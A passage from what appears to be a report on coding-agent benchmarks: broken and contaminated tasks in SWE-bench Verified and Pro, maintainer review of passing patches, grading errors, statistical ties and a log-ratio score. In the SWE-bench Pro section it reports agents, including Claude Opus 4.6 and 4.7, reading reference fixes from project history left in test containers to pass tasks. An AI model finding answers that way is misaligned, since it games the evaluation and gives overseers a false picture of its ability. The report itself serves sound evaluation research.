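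The newest models may pass these faulty tasks because they remember the fixes, but passing doesn't prove it, since some of the tasks may be possible to pass honestly. OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible", and its selection rule let in problems that o3 solved in some of its runs. An agent that has picked up a project's naming habits might guess a function's name, and one that fixes related bugs without being asked would pass some of the tests that are too wide.

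The inference also depends on the reviewers being right. On Brand and Denain's figures, the ceiling would be between 90% and 95%. Mythos Preview's 93.9% would fall within that range, but Opus 5's 97.0% would exceed it. But OpenAI audited only the problems that were difficult for o3, so if some of the other 362 also have faults, the ceiling is below 84%.

An agent might also find the answer on the computer, because a copy of a project usually includes its history, which may contain the later fix. Epoch AI deletes all history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access. Vals AI describes isolated sandboxes but does not mention deleting the history.

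In Vals AI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 45 of the tasks that reviewers had rated at more than an hour, and all 18 of its failures were on shorter ones. This is hard to explain by skill alone, because longer repairs offer more chances to go wrong and one would expect them to fail more often. Perhaps the short issues are vaguer, or perhaps the model had seen the long fixes, but we can't tell from the scores.

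OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and advised other developers to use a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. That recommendation lasted until July. Anthropic continued to report Verified results, and R&D World's June 2026 table lists Verified scores for four Anthropic models but none for GPT-5.5.

### Would a maintainer accept the fix?

OpenAI's audit examined whether the tests reject good work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines the opposite error, accepting bad work, which matters more to anyone who treats a high score as a warning.

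METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest). They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. Five models had written the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

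The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree, standards change, and an old fix can look odd out of context, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower than under the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. According to METR, roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the bug, failures that a test suite is supposed to catch.

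METR limits its conclusions because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. Better prompting might also prevent many of the complaints about style. The sample covers three projects, one scaffold, and no model later than September 2025. The result therefore concerns unrevised patches, and a company that let agents submit code without review would take on the faults that the maintainers caught.

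The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a good patch. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI, which found faulty tests in more than half of the problems it examined. OpenAI's reviewers judged whether a valid fix could fail, while METR's judged whether a particular failed patch was valid. Weak models write many patches that are wrong, even for tasks with bad tests. METR's 27 tasks are also few, and they leave out Django and sympy, which supply most of the benchmark, so the review could not have found flawed tests in those two projects.

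Tests can also miss damage to other parts of a project. Brand and Denain cite a study in which researchers ran the project's complete test suite and found that some passing patches had broken other functions. Later work with strengthened tests found more patches that had wrongly passed.

### Real progress behind the scores

Even so, most of the climb was probably real. Vals AI ran its models in the same simple scaffold, with the same tools and 500 tasks, so better scaffolding can't explain the differences between them. On the 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, GPT-5 completed 26%, Claude Opus 4.5 40%, Opus 4.8 74% and Opus 5 90%. Contamination could explain some of this, but the older models had also trained on public code, and Django's fixes were years old by then. Memorization could explain the whole gain only if it had increased enormously from one generation to the next.

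Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 by 9.5 points on a version of SWE-bench in nine programming languages, and scored 59.0% to Opus 4.6's 27.1% on a version whose issues include screenshots. Those tasks also come from public projects, so they are not a clean test, but Anthropic found the same gap wherever it looked.

METR's maintainers saw improvement as well. The share of patches they would merge grew about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but METR regards that difference as weak evidence. The gap falls to about 4 points a year, which is not statistically significant, when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time. The tests also did not measure some of the progress. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main change was cleaner code, which does not raise a SWE-bench score. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the share of patches that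 maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many more patches failed only on style.

Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects without help. That still seems about right for familiar public code, if "fix" means passing the tests. Saturation is weak evidence that models can do larger jobs, because 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and the typical one changes a handful of lines.

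The benchmark was most useful as a warning between about 30% and 80%, when a rise of ten points meant fifty more repaired bugs and faulty tests had little effect. Near the top, the meaning of a score depends heavily on the benchmark's ceiling, the share of tasks that can be solved. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the scores into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. When the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%, the estimated horizon rose from 6 hours to 34. The commenter had never published the method, because nobody knew where the ceiling was. If it is 100%, Mythos Preview failed 6% of the solvable tasks. If it is 95%, the model failed about 1%, and its horizon would be far longer.

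## SWE-bench Pro: a successor recommended in February 2026 and withdrawn in July

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks from the data company Scale AI. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, when it published an audit in which about 30% of the public tasks were judged broken. By then the best reported score was above 80%, which should be hard to reach if so many tasks don't work.

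### What Scale AI changed

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. As in the original SWE-bench, each task comes from a real code change, and the project's tests check the result. Most of the differences from the original address complaints about the Verified set.

Of the 500 tasks in Verified, 161 need a change of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues required at least 10 lines for Pro, and their average solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. Pro also adds Go, JavaScript and TypeScript to Verified's Python, and takes no more than 100 tasks from any project, so that none can dominate as Django did in Verified.

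Some tests demand details no agent could know, so people rewrote each problem description and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where necessary, they also gave the names of the functions and classes that the tests call. For example, one task asks the agent to add Google Books as a backup data source for Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, and the requirements specify that one function must be called stage_from_google_books. GPT-5 completed 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. The additions also make the tasks less realistic. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, uses the Open Library task as an example of over-specified instructions, which contain about 6,000 characters and 39 code identifiers.

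Scale AI split the tasks into three sets to limit contamination. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, and the held-out set has 858 from 12 others. All these projects use copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code, but a developer that ignores the licence can still download it. The commercial set is better protected because its 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 start-ups, which sold Scale AI access.

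### From 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public set rose 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. The starting figure is low partly because Scale AI ran GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with at most 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort and without the cost cap, GPT-5 scored 41.8%, so about a third of the rise was already available at launch with a larger budget.

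OpenAI does not name the model that scored 80.3%. It was probably Claude Fable 5, which scored 80.0% in a list of developers' own scores reproduced by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Scores on this benchmark also depend on the developer's choice of scaffold. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on that list and 41.0% in Scale AI's runs. The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, was 61.5% in October 2026, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but Scale AI had not tested Fable 5 or any later Anthropic model.

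Some agents looked up the answers in the containers that Scale AI distributed for running the tasks. The containers held each project's full history, including the later fix, which a simple search finds. Morph describes a bug report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6, running in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, did this on 21 of 100 tasks. The scaffold's maintainers closed the report within a week. The top five entries on Scale AI's leaderboard used the same scaffold, and according to Morph the company has not said whether they used the corrected version. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, altered the official environment so that agents could not read solutions from the history.

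### Public and commercial scores

Models can't have memorised the code in the commercial set, because it was never public. If memorisation explained the high public scores, models should score much lower on the commercial set, and the gap should widen as they trained on more of the public code. The table gives scores that Scale AI obtained on both sets under similar conditions.

| Model | Conditions | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
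|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025, capped | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 2025, capped | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026, mini-SWE-agent | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| Muse Spark | 2026, mini-SWE-agent | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026, mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 2026, mini-SWE-agent | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Public scores more than doubled, but the typical gap between public and commercial scores hardly changed. With 276 commercial tasks, the margins of error are around 6 points, so the gap for Opus 4.6 could be chance, but the gaps for GPT-5.4 and Muse Spark 1.1 are too large to be. Larger reported gaps are less reliable. Morph compares Claude Sonnet 4's 9.1% on the commercial set with 42.7% on the public set, but the public figure seems to come from a run with a bigger budget. Under the caps, Sonnet 4 scored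 17.6% on the public set.

A steady gap of about 10 points may only mean that the start-ups' code is harder to work with, which is how Deng and colleagues explain it. The held-out set could separate the explanations, because its tasks are of the same kind as the public ones but nobody outside Scale AI has seen them. A model that did worse on the held-out tasks than on the public ones would probably have benefited from tuning or from seeing the published tasks. Scale Labs says it will not publish the held-out results.

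The commercial scores are the best evidence that much of the progress was real. The top score rose from 17.8% to 51.5% in less than ten months, on code that models are very unlikely to have seen in training. Some of that rise must come from the newer scaffold and larger budgets, and some could come from project histories if the commercial containers also included them. There are no commercial scores for the models with reported scores of 80% or more on the public set, where memorization is the biggest concern.

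### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in stages. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex then investigated each one several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish a missing requirement from one that a careful programmer would infer. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were broken.

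Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming a view from the instructions, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts.

As in Verified, some tests require details the instructions don't mention, and some enforce requirements an agent could not infer. OpenAI also found misleading instructions and tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two.

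Scale AI's requirement lists were supposed to prevent most of this, but people had to write them by reading the tests, so any detail a writer overlooked would be missing from the list.

The 30% could be too high, because the engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had already flagged, and people who know this may be quicker to find fault. It could also be too low, because nobody gave the remaining 445 tasks the same scrutiny.

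OpenAI also competes on this benchmark. It published the audit the day before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the dates in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 64.6% on Pro, about 15 points behind Claude Fable 5, so it stood to gain if people stopped trusting the benchmark. But the audit also exposed OpenAI's own mistake in recommending Pro in February, and others had already found similar faults.

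### Datacurve's figures

Datacurve, another data company, had audited the Pro checkers in May and reported 8% false positives (wrong work that passed) and 25% false negatives (correct work that failed). VentureBeat gives 8.5% and 24%, and says the checkers misjudged about a third of the trials. That total is right only if both rates are shares of all trials. If the first is a share of the wrong submissions and the second a share of the correct ones, the overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%. Either way, the false negative rate was higher than the false positive rate.

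Datacurve has an interest too, since it launched a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, in the same announcement. It describes Pro's tasks as single-file changes, but Deng and colleagues report an average of 4.1 files. According to Morph, Datacurve's audit also flagged Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for reading the solution from the project history on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. If that is right, the leak inflated Anthropic's scores relative to OpenAI's.

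### Scoring 80% when 30% of tasks are broken

A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents judged 200 tasks broken, which leaves 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, which raises the minimum to 105.

Lax tests account for some of these. For 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, the engineers most often chose insufficient testing as the main fault. The agents did so for 4.1%, or 30 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 26 of the other 170 broken tasks by the agents' count (15%), or 36 of 180 by the engineers' (20%). Those other tasks have tests or instructions that work against a correct solution. Good guesses at what the tests expect could explain that many passes, as they could on Verified.

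Guessing is a weaker explanation for newer models. Anthropic reports 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. If it ran the original 731 tasks, the same calculation gives at least 96 of the 170, or 106 of the 180, more than half on either count. As on Verified, we can't tell from the scores whether the model recalled the fixes or found them in the history, or whether the tests were fairer than OpenAI's reviewers thought. In every case, the last 20 points are weaker evidence of programming ability than the first 60.

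### A repaired version

Scale AI in effect responded with SWE-Bench Pro V2, released on 22 September. Morph reports that V2 has 642 public tasks, 89 fewer than before, and that every task's reference solution passes. Agents work offline, and their results are graded in a fresh copy of the environment.

OpenAI had called at least 200 tasks broken, so Scale AI must have repaired more than a hundred of them or disagreed that they were broken. The fact that the reference solutions pass doesn't show that the remaining tasks are sound, because a test can accept the solution it was written for and reject every other correct one. The new version makes old and new scores harder to compare. Opus 5.5's 89.9% fits both 657 passes out of the original's 731 tasks and 577 out of V2's 642, so the percentage alone doesn't show which version Anthropic ran. It was probably the original, since V2 came out on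 the day Anthropic released the model.

### What developers report instead

OpenAI asked for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing, but did not name a replacement. Developers have since reported results on different benchmarks. Morph found no Pro score for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic went back to Pro for Opus 5.5. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 with results on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench (tasks at the command line) and a benchmark of its own. *Intern-S2-Preview* still uses Pro, along with SWE-bench Multilingual, the nine-language version of the older benchmark. The Center for AI Safety chose Pro for a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains.

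DeepSWE has 113 tasks, and its reference solutions average 668 lines, about six times as long as Pro's. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so no project history contains the answer. The checkers are hand-written and test what the software does. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions on Pro. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73. The models had not changed, so the choice of benchmark alone could change which company appears to be ahead.

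Low scores on a new benchmark deserve as much suspicion as high scores on an old one. The makers of Terminal-Bench built Harbor-Index, a collection of hard tasks on which no agent they tested reached 30%. They found that the tasks no leading agent could solve were often broken, and that most of the work was separating broken tasks from difficult ones.

### What outsiders can't check

Keeping tasks private protects a benchmark from contamination and tuning, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. OpenAI could audit the public set because anyone can download it. DeepSWE is open too, and within a week of its release Kim (2026, *Auditing DeepSWE*) was testing whether its reference solutions passed their own checkers. Nobody outside Scale AI can audit the 276 commercial tasks. The same process produced them, so they probably have similar faults, and some of the score gap between the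 public and commercial sets could come from worse tests rather than harder code. Scale AI could let independent engineers review a sample in confidence, and it could also publish the held-out scores without revealing any tasks.

The difficulty is greater when the private set is small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark made entirely from code licensed from companies, covering work such as billing and tax calculations. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, completed 38.8% of its runs. Eight configurations made 640 runs on only ten tasks, so a single faulty checker could move an agent's score by up to ten points, and an outsider would have no way to find it.

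## Re-scoring published runs: grading errors and ties at the top

When developers publish their agents' full runs, outsiders can regrade them and see how much the scores depended on the grading. In July 2026, Qian and seven co-authors regraded 150 runs that had counted as failures on five benchmarks. In November 2026, Dong and colleagues re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks, mainly to find out why the leading agents' scores are so close together. Two people worked on both studies, so agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams.

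### 150 failures, marked again

Qian's team used public runs that include the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. The runs came from WebArena, OSWorld, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on pictures), WorkArena (office administration in ServiceNow's software) and AssistantBench (questions answered by searching the live web). The team spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across types of program.

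OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet separately judged whether, in each run, the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected acceptable work, the task was impossible, or there was too little evidence to tell. For real failures, they also named a cause. The models disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74 runs. Two groups of people then judged those runs and 30 others, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. Where the two groups agreed, the team used their label. Otherwise, it used the majority label among the four judgments. For the remaining 46 runs, the team kept the label the two models shared.

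By this process, 23 of the 150 failing verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Five more runs were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failed runs checked | Acceptable work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
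| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

In one WebArena run, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the checker marked the answer wrong. An OSWorld task about the computer's battery level was broken because the virtual machine has no battery. In an AssistantBench run, the agent searched for a place to eat but got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. The agent was at fault, however, in a WorkArena run where it clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

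The order of the five benchmarks is uncertain because each has so few runs. WorkArena's zero errors in 24 runs is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and WebArena's true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 42%. The judges also disagreed. On the 104 runs that all four judged, Claude considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each considered 13.5% wrong, and the other human group considered 20.2% wrong. These were mostly the hard cases, so the judges would presumably agree more often on a random sample.

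When the team removed the screenshots, each model changed 12 or 13 of its verdicts. One model then found 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A leaderboard that collects only text logs would therefore hide many of its checker's mistakes.

The team sampled only failures, so its corrections can only raise scores. If an agent scores 60% on OSWorld and the checker wrongly rejected 14% of its failures, the rate in the sample, its corrected score would be about 66%. Correcting wrong passes would lower the score, but the team did not look for them. The share of wrong verdicts among failures also depends on how good the agent is. A flawless agent would fail only where the checker or the task was at fault, so all its failures would be wrong verdicts. For today's best agents the share is probably well above 15%.

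Of the 122 real failures, 36 came from repeating an action that had no effect, as in the WorkArena case. Misplaced clicks and other execution errors caused only 17. Qian's team points out that a program could detect much of the repetition by comparing consecutive screenshots. A scaffold that did this during a run might raise a model's score without changing the model.

### Stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified

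*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the opposite error on SWE-bench Verified, bad fixes that had passed. A project's tests are written to confirm one programmer's fix, so they can easily miss mistakes in someone else's.

The researchers had GPT-5 write extra tests in two rounds. In the first, it wrote tests for the code around the fix, including lines that no existing test ran. In the second, it wrote faulty versions of the correct fix that still passed, and then tests to catch them. It also loosened tests that rejected harmless variants. The researchers then inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests required details specific to the original fix. They corrected those before reporting their main results.

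One Django task is to change how the program hands a password to a database. The password has to be text at that point, but the original test tries only a text password. The new tests also try other types, such as numbers, and 25 patches that had previously passed now fail.

The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. SWE-bench Pro's tests seem no better, since the average score fell by 16.5 points on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, compared with 14.6 points on Verified.

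Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. The Django issue asks for a change in how the program passes the password and does not mention numeric passwords. OpenAI's reviewers might have classed the new test as one that checks behaviour the issue never describes. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers the rejection rate to 15.2%. But Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and found real faults, with wrong logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. An earlier method that also added tests had rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches, so the count depends heavily on how thorough the added tests are.

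### Statistical tiers

Leaderboards rank agents even when their scores differ by a fraction of a point. Two agents on the same benchmark attempt the same tasks, so only the tasks that one solves and the other fails can separate them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of July 2026. Neighbours in the top thirty typically differed on 61 of the 500 tasks and finished one task apart, a split of 31 to 30. For the usual 95% significance, the split would have to be about 39 to 22, or a gap of 3.4 points. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close to a significant difference.

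A statistical tier is a group of agents whose results are too close to separate in this way. A researcher forms tiers by going down the ranking from the top. Each agent joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new tier. Dong and colleagues test all the pairs together and keep the chance of any false split at about 5%. Their stricter test detects a gap of about 6.3 points 80% of the time.

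By this method, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified formed a single tier in September 2026, with 3.6 points between first and tenth. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one tier. On OSWorld-Verified, seven of the top ten had released results for each task, and those seven formed two tiers.

None of the ten SWE-bench agents passed more than about 80% of the tasks, but 91% of the tasks were passed by at least one of them. Some of those passes would fail under stricter tests, and ten agents have more chances than one to pass a task by luck. Even so, a better agent could have scored higher. In the July copy of the leaderboard, Liu and colleagues counted 285 tasks that all of the top ten had solved and 51 that none had. Only the other 164 of the 500 tasks could distinguish the top ten from one another.

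Agents in one tier may still differ in ability, because a tie means only that the data are insufficient to show a difference. An agent can tie with the one above it and the one below it while those two differ significantly from each other. The tier boundaries also depend on the rule used to draw them. On nearly the same leaderboard, the top tier had 8 members under the lenient version of Liu and colleagues' rule, 19 under the stricter version, and 23 under Dong and colleagues' method. The ties between neighbours appear under all three.

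### Better marking and random deletion

Correcting test errors should make a ranking more accurate. Dong and colleagues checked this with the tests from *SWE-ABS*, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously passing patches. The rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, a wider spread than chance would explain. After the correction, 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs of agents that had not been tied swapped places.

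The researchers then deleted the same share of each agent's passes, about a sixth, at random. This also reversed about 8 pairs (4 to 11 in most repetitions), so correcting the tests disturbed the order of neighbours no more than random deletion did. The agents were so close together that their original order meant little, although Yu and colleagues had taken the reshuffling, in which the leader dropped to fifth place, as a sign that weak tests had distorted the ranking.

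The correction revealed larger differences between agents, shrinking the top tier from 23 to 5. Better tests can therefore identify a leading group, even though they cannot show which of its members is best. The other 18 agents remained almost entirely tied with one another.

### ALE-Bench and the median human

A pass/fail score also doesn't show how far an agent exceeds the pass mark. Dong and colleagues tested how much this matters on *ALE-Bench* (2025), a set of 40 programming contest problems where a perfect solution is out of reach and entrants look for the best one they can find. The official score measures contest performance. On one problem, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2,545, GPT-4.1 mini 1,395 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −70.

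By the average of these figures, the top ten of 145 models fell into three tiers. The researchers then re-scored the same runs pass/fail, as a typical agent benchmark would, passing those that did at least as well as the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten became one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but pass/fail scoring gave no credit for the margin. Partial credit for runs below the median did not help, but credit for results above it restored the three tiers. With that credit, the saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues, adapted to runs on the same tasks, fell to 0.03 from 1.00 under pass/fail scoring.

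Saturated benchmarks are usually replaced with harder ones, so the researchers also tried a higher pass mark. With the contest winner as the standard, the top ten among models released after 2025 split into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. A forecaster watching that score would have seen almost nothing for years and then a sudden rise, although the models had been improving all along. A pass mark tuned to separate the earlier models put the later top ten back in one tier. Raising the pass mark on a fixed set of tasks therefore helps distinguish stronger models but makes weaker ones harder to tell apart. The experiment did not add new tasks, as a real successor benchmark would.

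### The log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score for tasks that produce a quantity, such as a running time or a contest result. Let J be the agent's result, J_base a weak starting point and J_ref a strong human or expert result, with larger values better. An agent that fails the task's basic check scores 0. Otherwise its score is

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

with a floor of 0 and a cap of 3. The starting point scores 0 and the expert result scores 1. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert made it four times as fast. The table compares this score with a pass mark at the expert's level and with a linear scale.

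| Agent's speedup | Pass/fail | Linear score | Log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 times | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 256 times | 1 | 85 | 3 (4 without the cap) |

The logarithm gives every doubling of speed the same credit. On a linear scale, one very large speedup can dominate the average. An agent that reached 256 times on one task and failed nine others would average 8.5, while an agent that matched the expert on all ten would average 1. With the log-ratio score, the two averages are 0.3 and 1. The cap limits scores on tasks where the expert barely improved the speed. If the expert gained 0.1%, an agent that doubled the speed would score 693 without the cap. The cap of 3 is a convention, but on ALE-Bench a cap of 2 or no cap led to similar rankings.

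The score helped most on ALE-Bench. The table shows the five benchmarks with a published quantity for each run, including the task set behind METR's time horizons.

| Benchmark | Runs better than the reference | Tiers in top ten, pass/fail | Tiers in top ten, log-ratio or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster real software) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
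| MLE-bench (machine learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | Not available |

SWE-fficiency included only seven models. On MLE-bench, pass/fail marking already separated the leaders, and graded scoring made them harder to tell apart because a few contests produced extreme values. The evidence that graded scoring breaks ties therefore comes largely from one benchmark with 40 tasks.

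Most desktop and bug-fixing tasks, such as deleting Amazon's cookies or patching a fault, have no quantity to grade. Dong and colleagues read the checkers of 30 OSWorld and 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found none that compared a quantity with a threshold. With samples that small, up to 10% or 15% of the tasks could still have such a checker. Rewriting a repair task to ask for the fastest working version, as SWE-fficiency does, would measure a different skill. For these benchmarks, the researchers recommend sounder checkers, more tasks or attempts, and published tiers instead of ranks.

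Terminal-Bench 2.0 lies in between, with a measurable quantity in 18 of its 89 tasks. In one of them the agent must speed up a slow database query, and the test times the new query but reports only whether it met a time limit. The researchers changed 13 such tests to print the number and ran four models three times on each. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes. On a task about investment portfolios, all their runs passed, but Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting code, while the other two models' typical solutions were 1.3 times as fast. Over the 13 tasks together, the printed numbers separated only one more pair of models than pass/fail did, and that result was borderline.

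### Turnover in model cards

A graded score with fixed reference points would also help with comparisons over time, which are now scarce. In the 57 model cards that Dong and colleagues read, dated 2024 to 2026, only about a third of the agent results could be compared with the previous flagship's, so no more than that could be followed across two generations. By their count, the last flagship card with a SWE-bench Verified score appeared in April 2026. Anthropic was still publishing such scores in June, so the date must depend on which models and documents they counted.

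The researchers treat this turnover as background, because companies drop benchmarks for many reasons, including contamination. They propose freezing and dating the starting point and the expert result, so that a new version of a benchmark can use the same scale as the old one. When they tested this by splitting ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, re-running three reference agents linked the halves almost as accurately as re-running every old model. Until benchmarks adopt this method, independent testers who keep the scaffold and tasks fixed, as Vals AI did for SWE-bench Verified, can supply some of the missing comparisons.

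### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 43% were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Larger test sets were less saturated, but this is partly built into the index, because its error term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones, and popularity made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for age.

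They did not examine how each benchmark scores a run, to which Dong and colleagues attribute much of the problem. Both explanations can be true. More tasks would help separate agents that are 2 points apart at 78%, but would not separate models that all clear a pass mark set too low. The sample of 60 includes SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench but leaves out WebArena and OSWorld because it covers only text benchmarks.

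Two of their cases, MATH-500 and LiveBench, both count as very highly saturated on the index, but they differ in a way that matters for warnings. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. On LiveBench, whose makers replace questions regularly, the five best scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other, so models still had about 20 points to gain.

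### What a tie means for a warning

A tie among the top agents makes it hard to choose the best coding agent, but it hardly affects risk monitoring, which depends on how capable the best agents are. Ten agents scoring 76% to 80% all show about the same level of skill. If they come from different developers, the tie also shows that no single company controls the capability.

A tie at the top of a leaderboard does not show that agents have reached a limit. The top scores on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard have been close together since early 2025, and the best are still just under 80%. Newer models have reached 97% in Vals AI's tests. Faulty tasks may explain part of that rise, but coding agents have still improved.

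Small steps are easy to miss for the same reason. If a company releases a model every two months and each scores 3 points higher than the last, every new model will be statistically tied with its predecessor. After a year the gain is 18 points, which is large enough to detect. A tester looking for early signs should therefore compare a new model with one from a year ago as well as with its predecessor.

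Grading errors matter more for a warning than ties because they change the score. An agent with 78% on SWE-bench Verified falls to about 64% if the stricter tests reject 17.7% of its passes. If a developer had promised extra safeguards at 70%, the promise would apply under the original tests but not under the stricter ones. On OSWorld, the known errors lower scores, since the audit found failed work that deserved to pass. Neither group measured both kinds of error on the same runs, so the net correction is unknown.

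Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model. Nine scaffolds running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 30 percentage points, while the top thirty entries span 9. Liu and colleagues could find a single usable model name for only 61 of the leaderboard's 134 entries. For the rest, an observer could not tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better scaffold.

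A low pass mark does the most harm because it hides how far above the mark a model performs. Five models that pass 39 of 40 contests appear to have saturated the benchmark, whether they narrowly beat the median human or win outright. A graded score would show the difference, but its scale is set by a weak entry and an expert's result, and nobody has worked out what score would indicate that a model is dangerous.

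## Agent benchmarks in developers' safety evaluations

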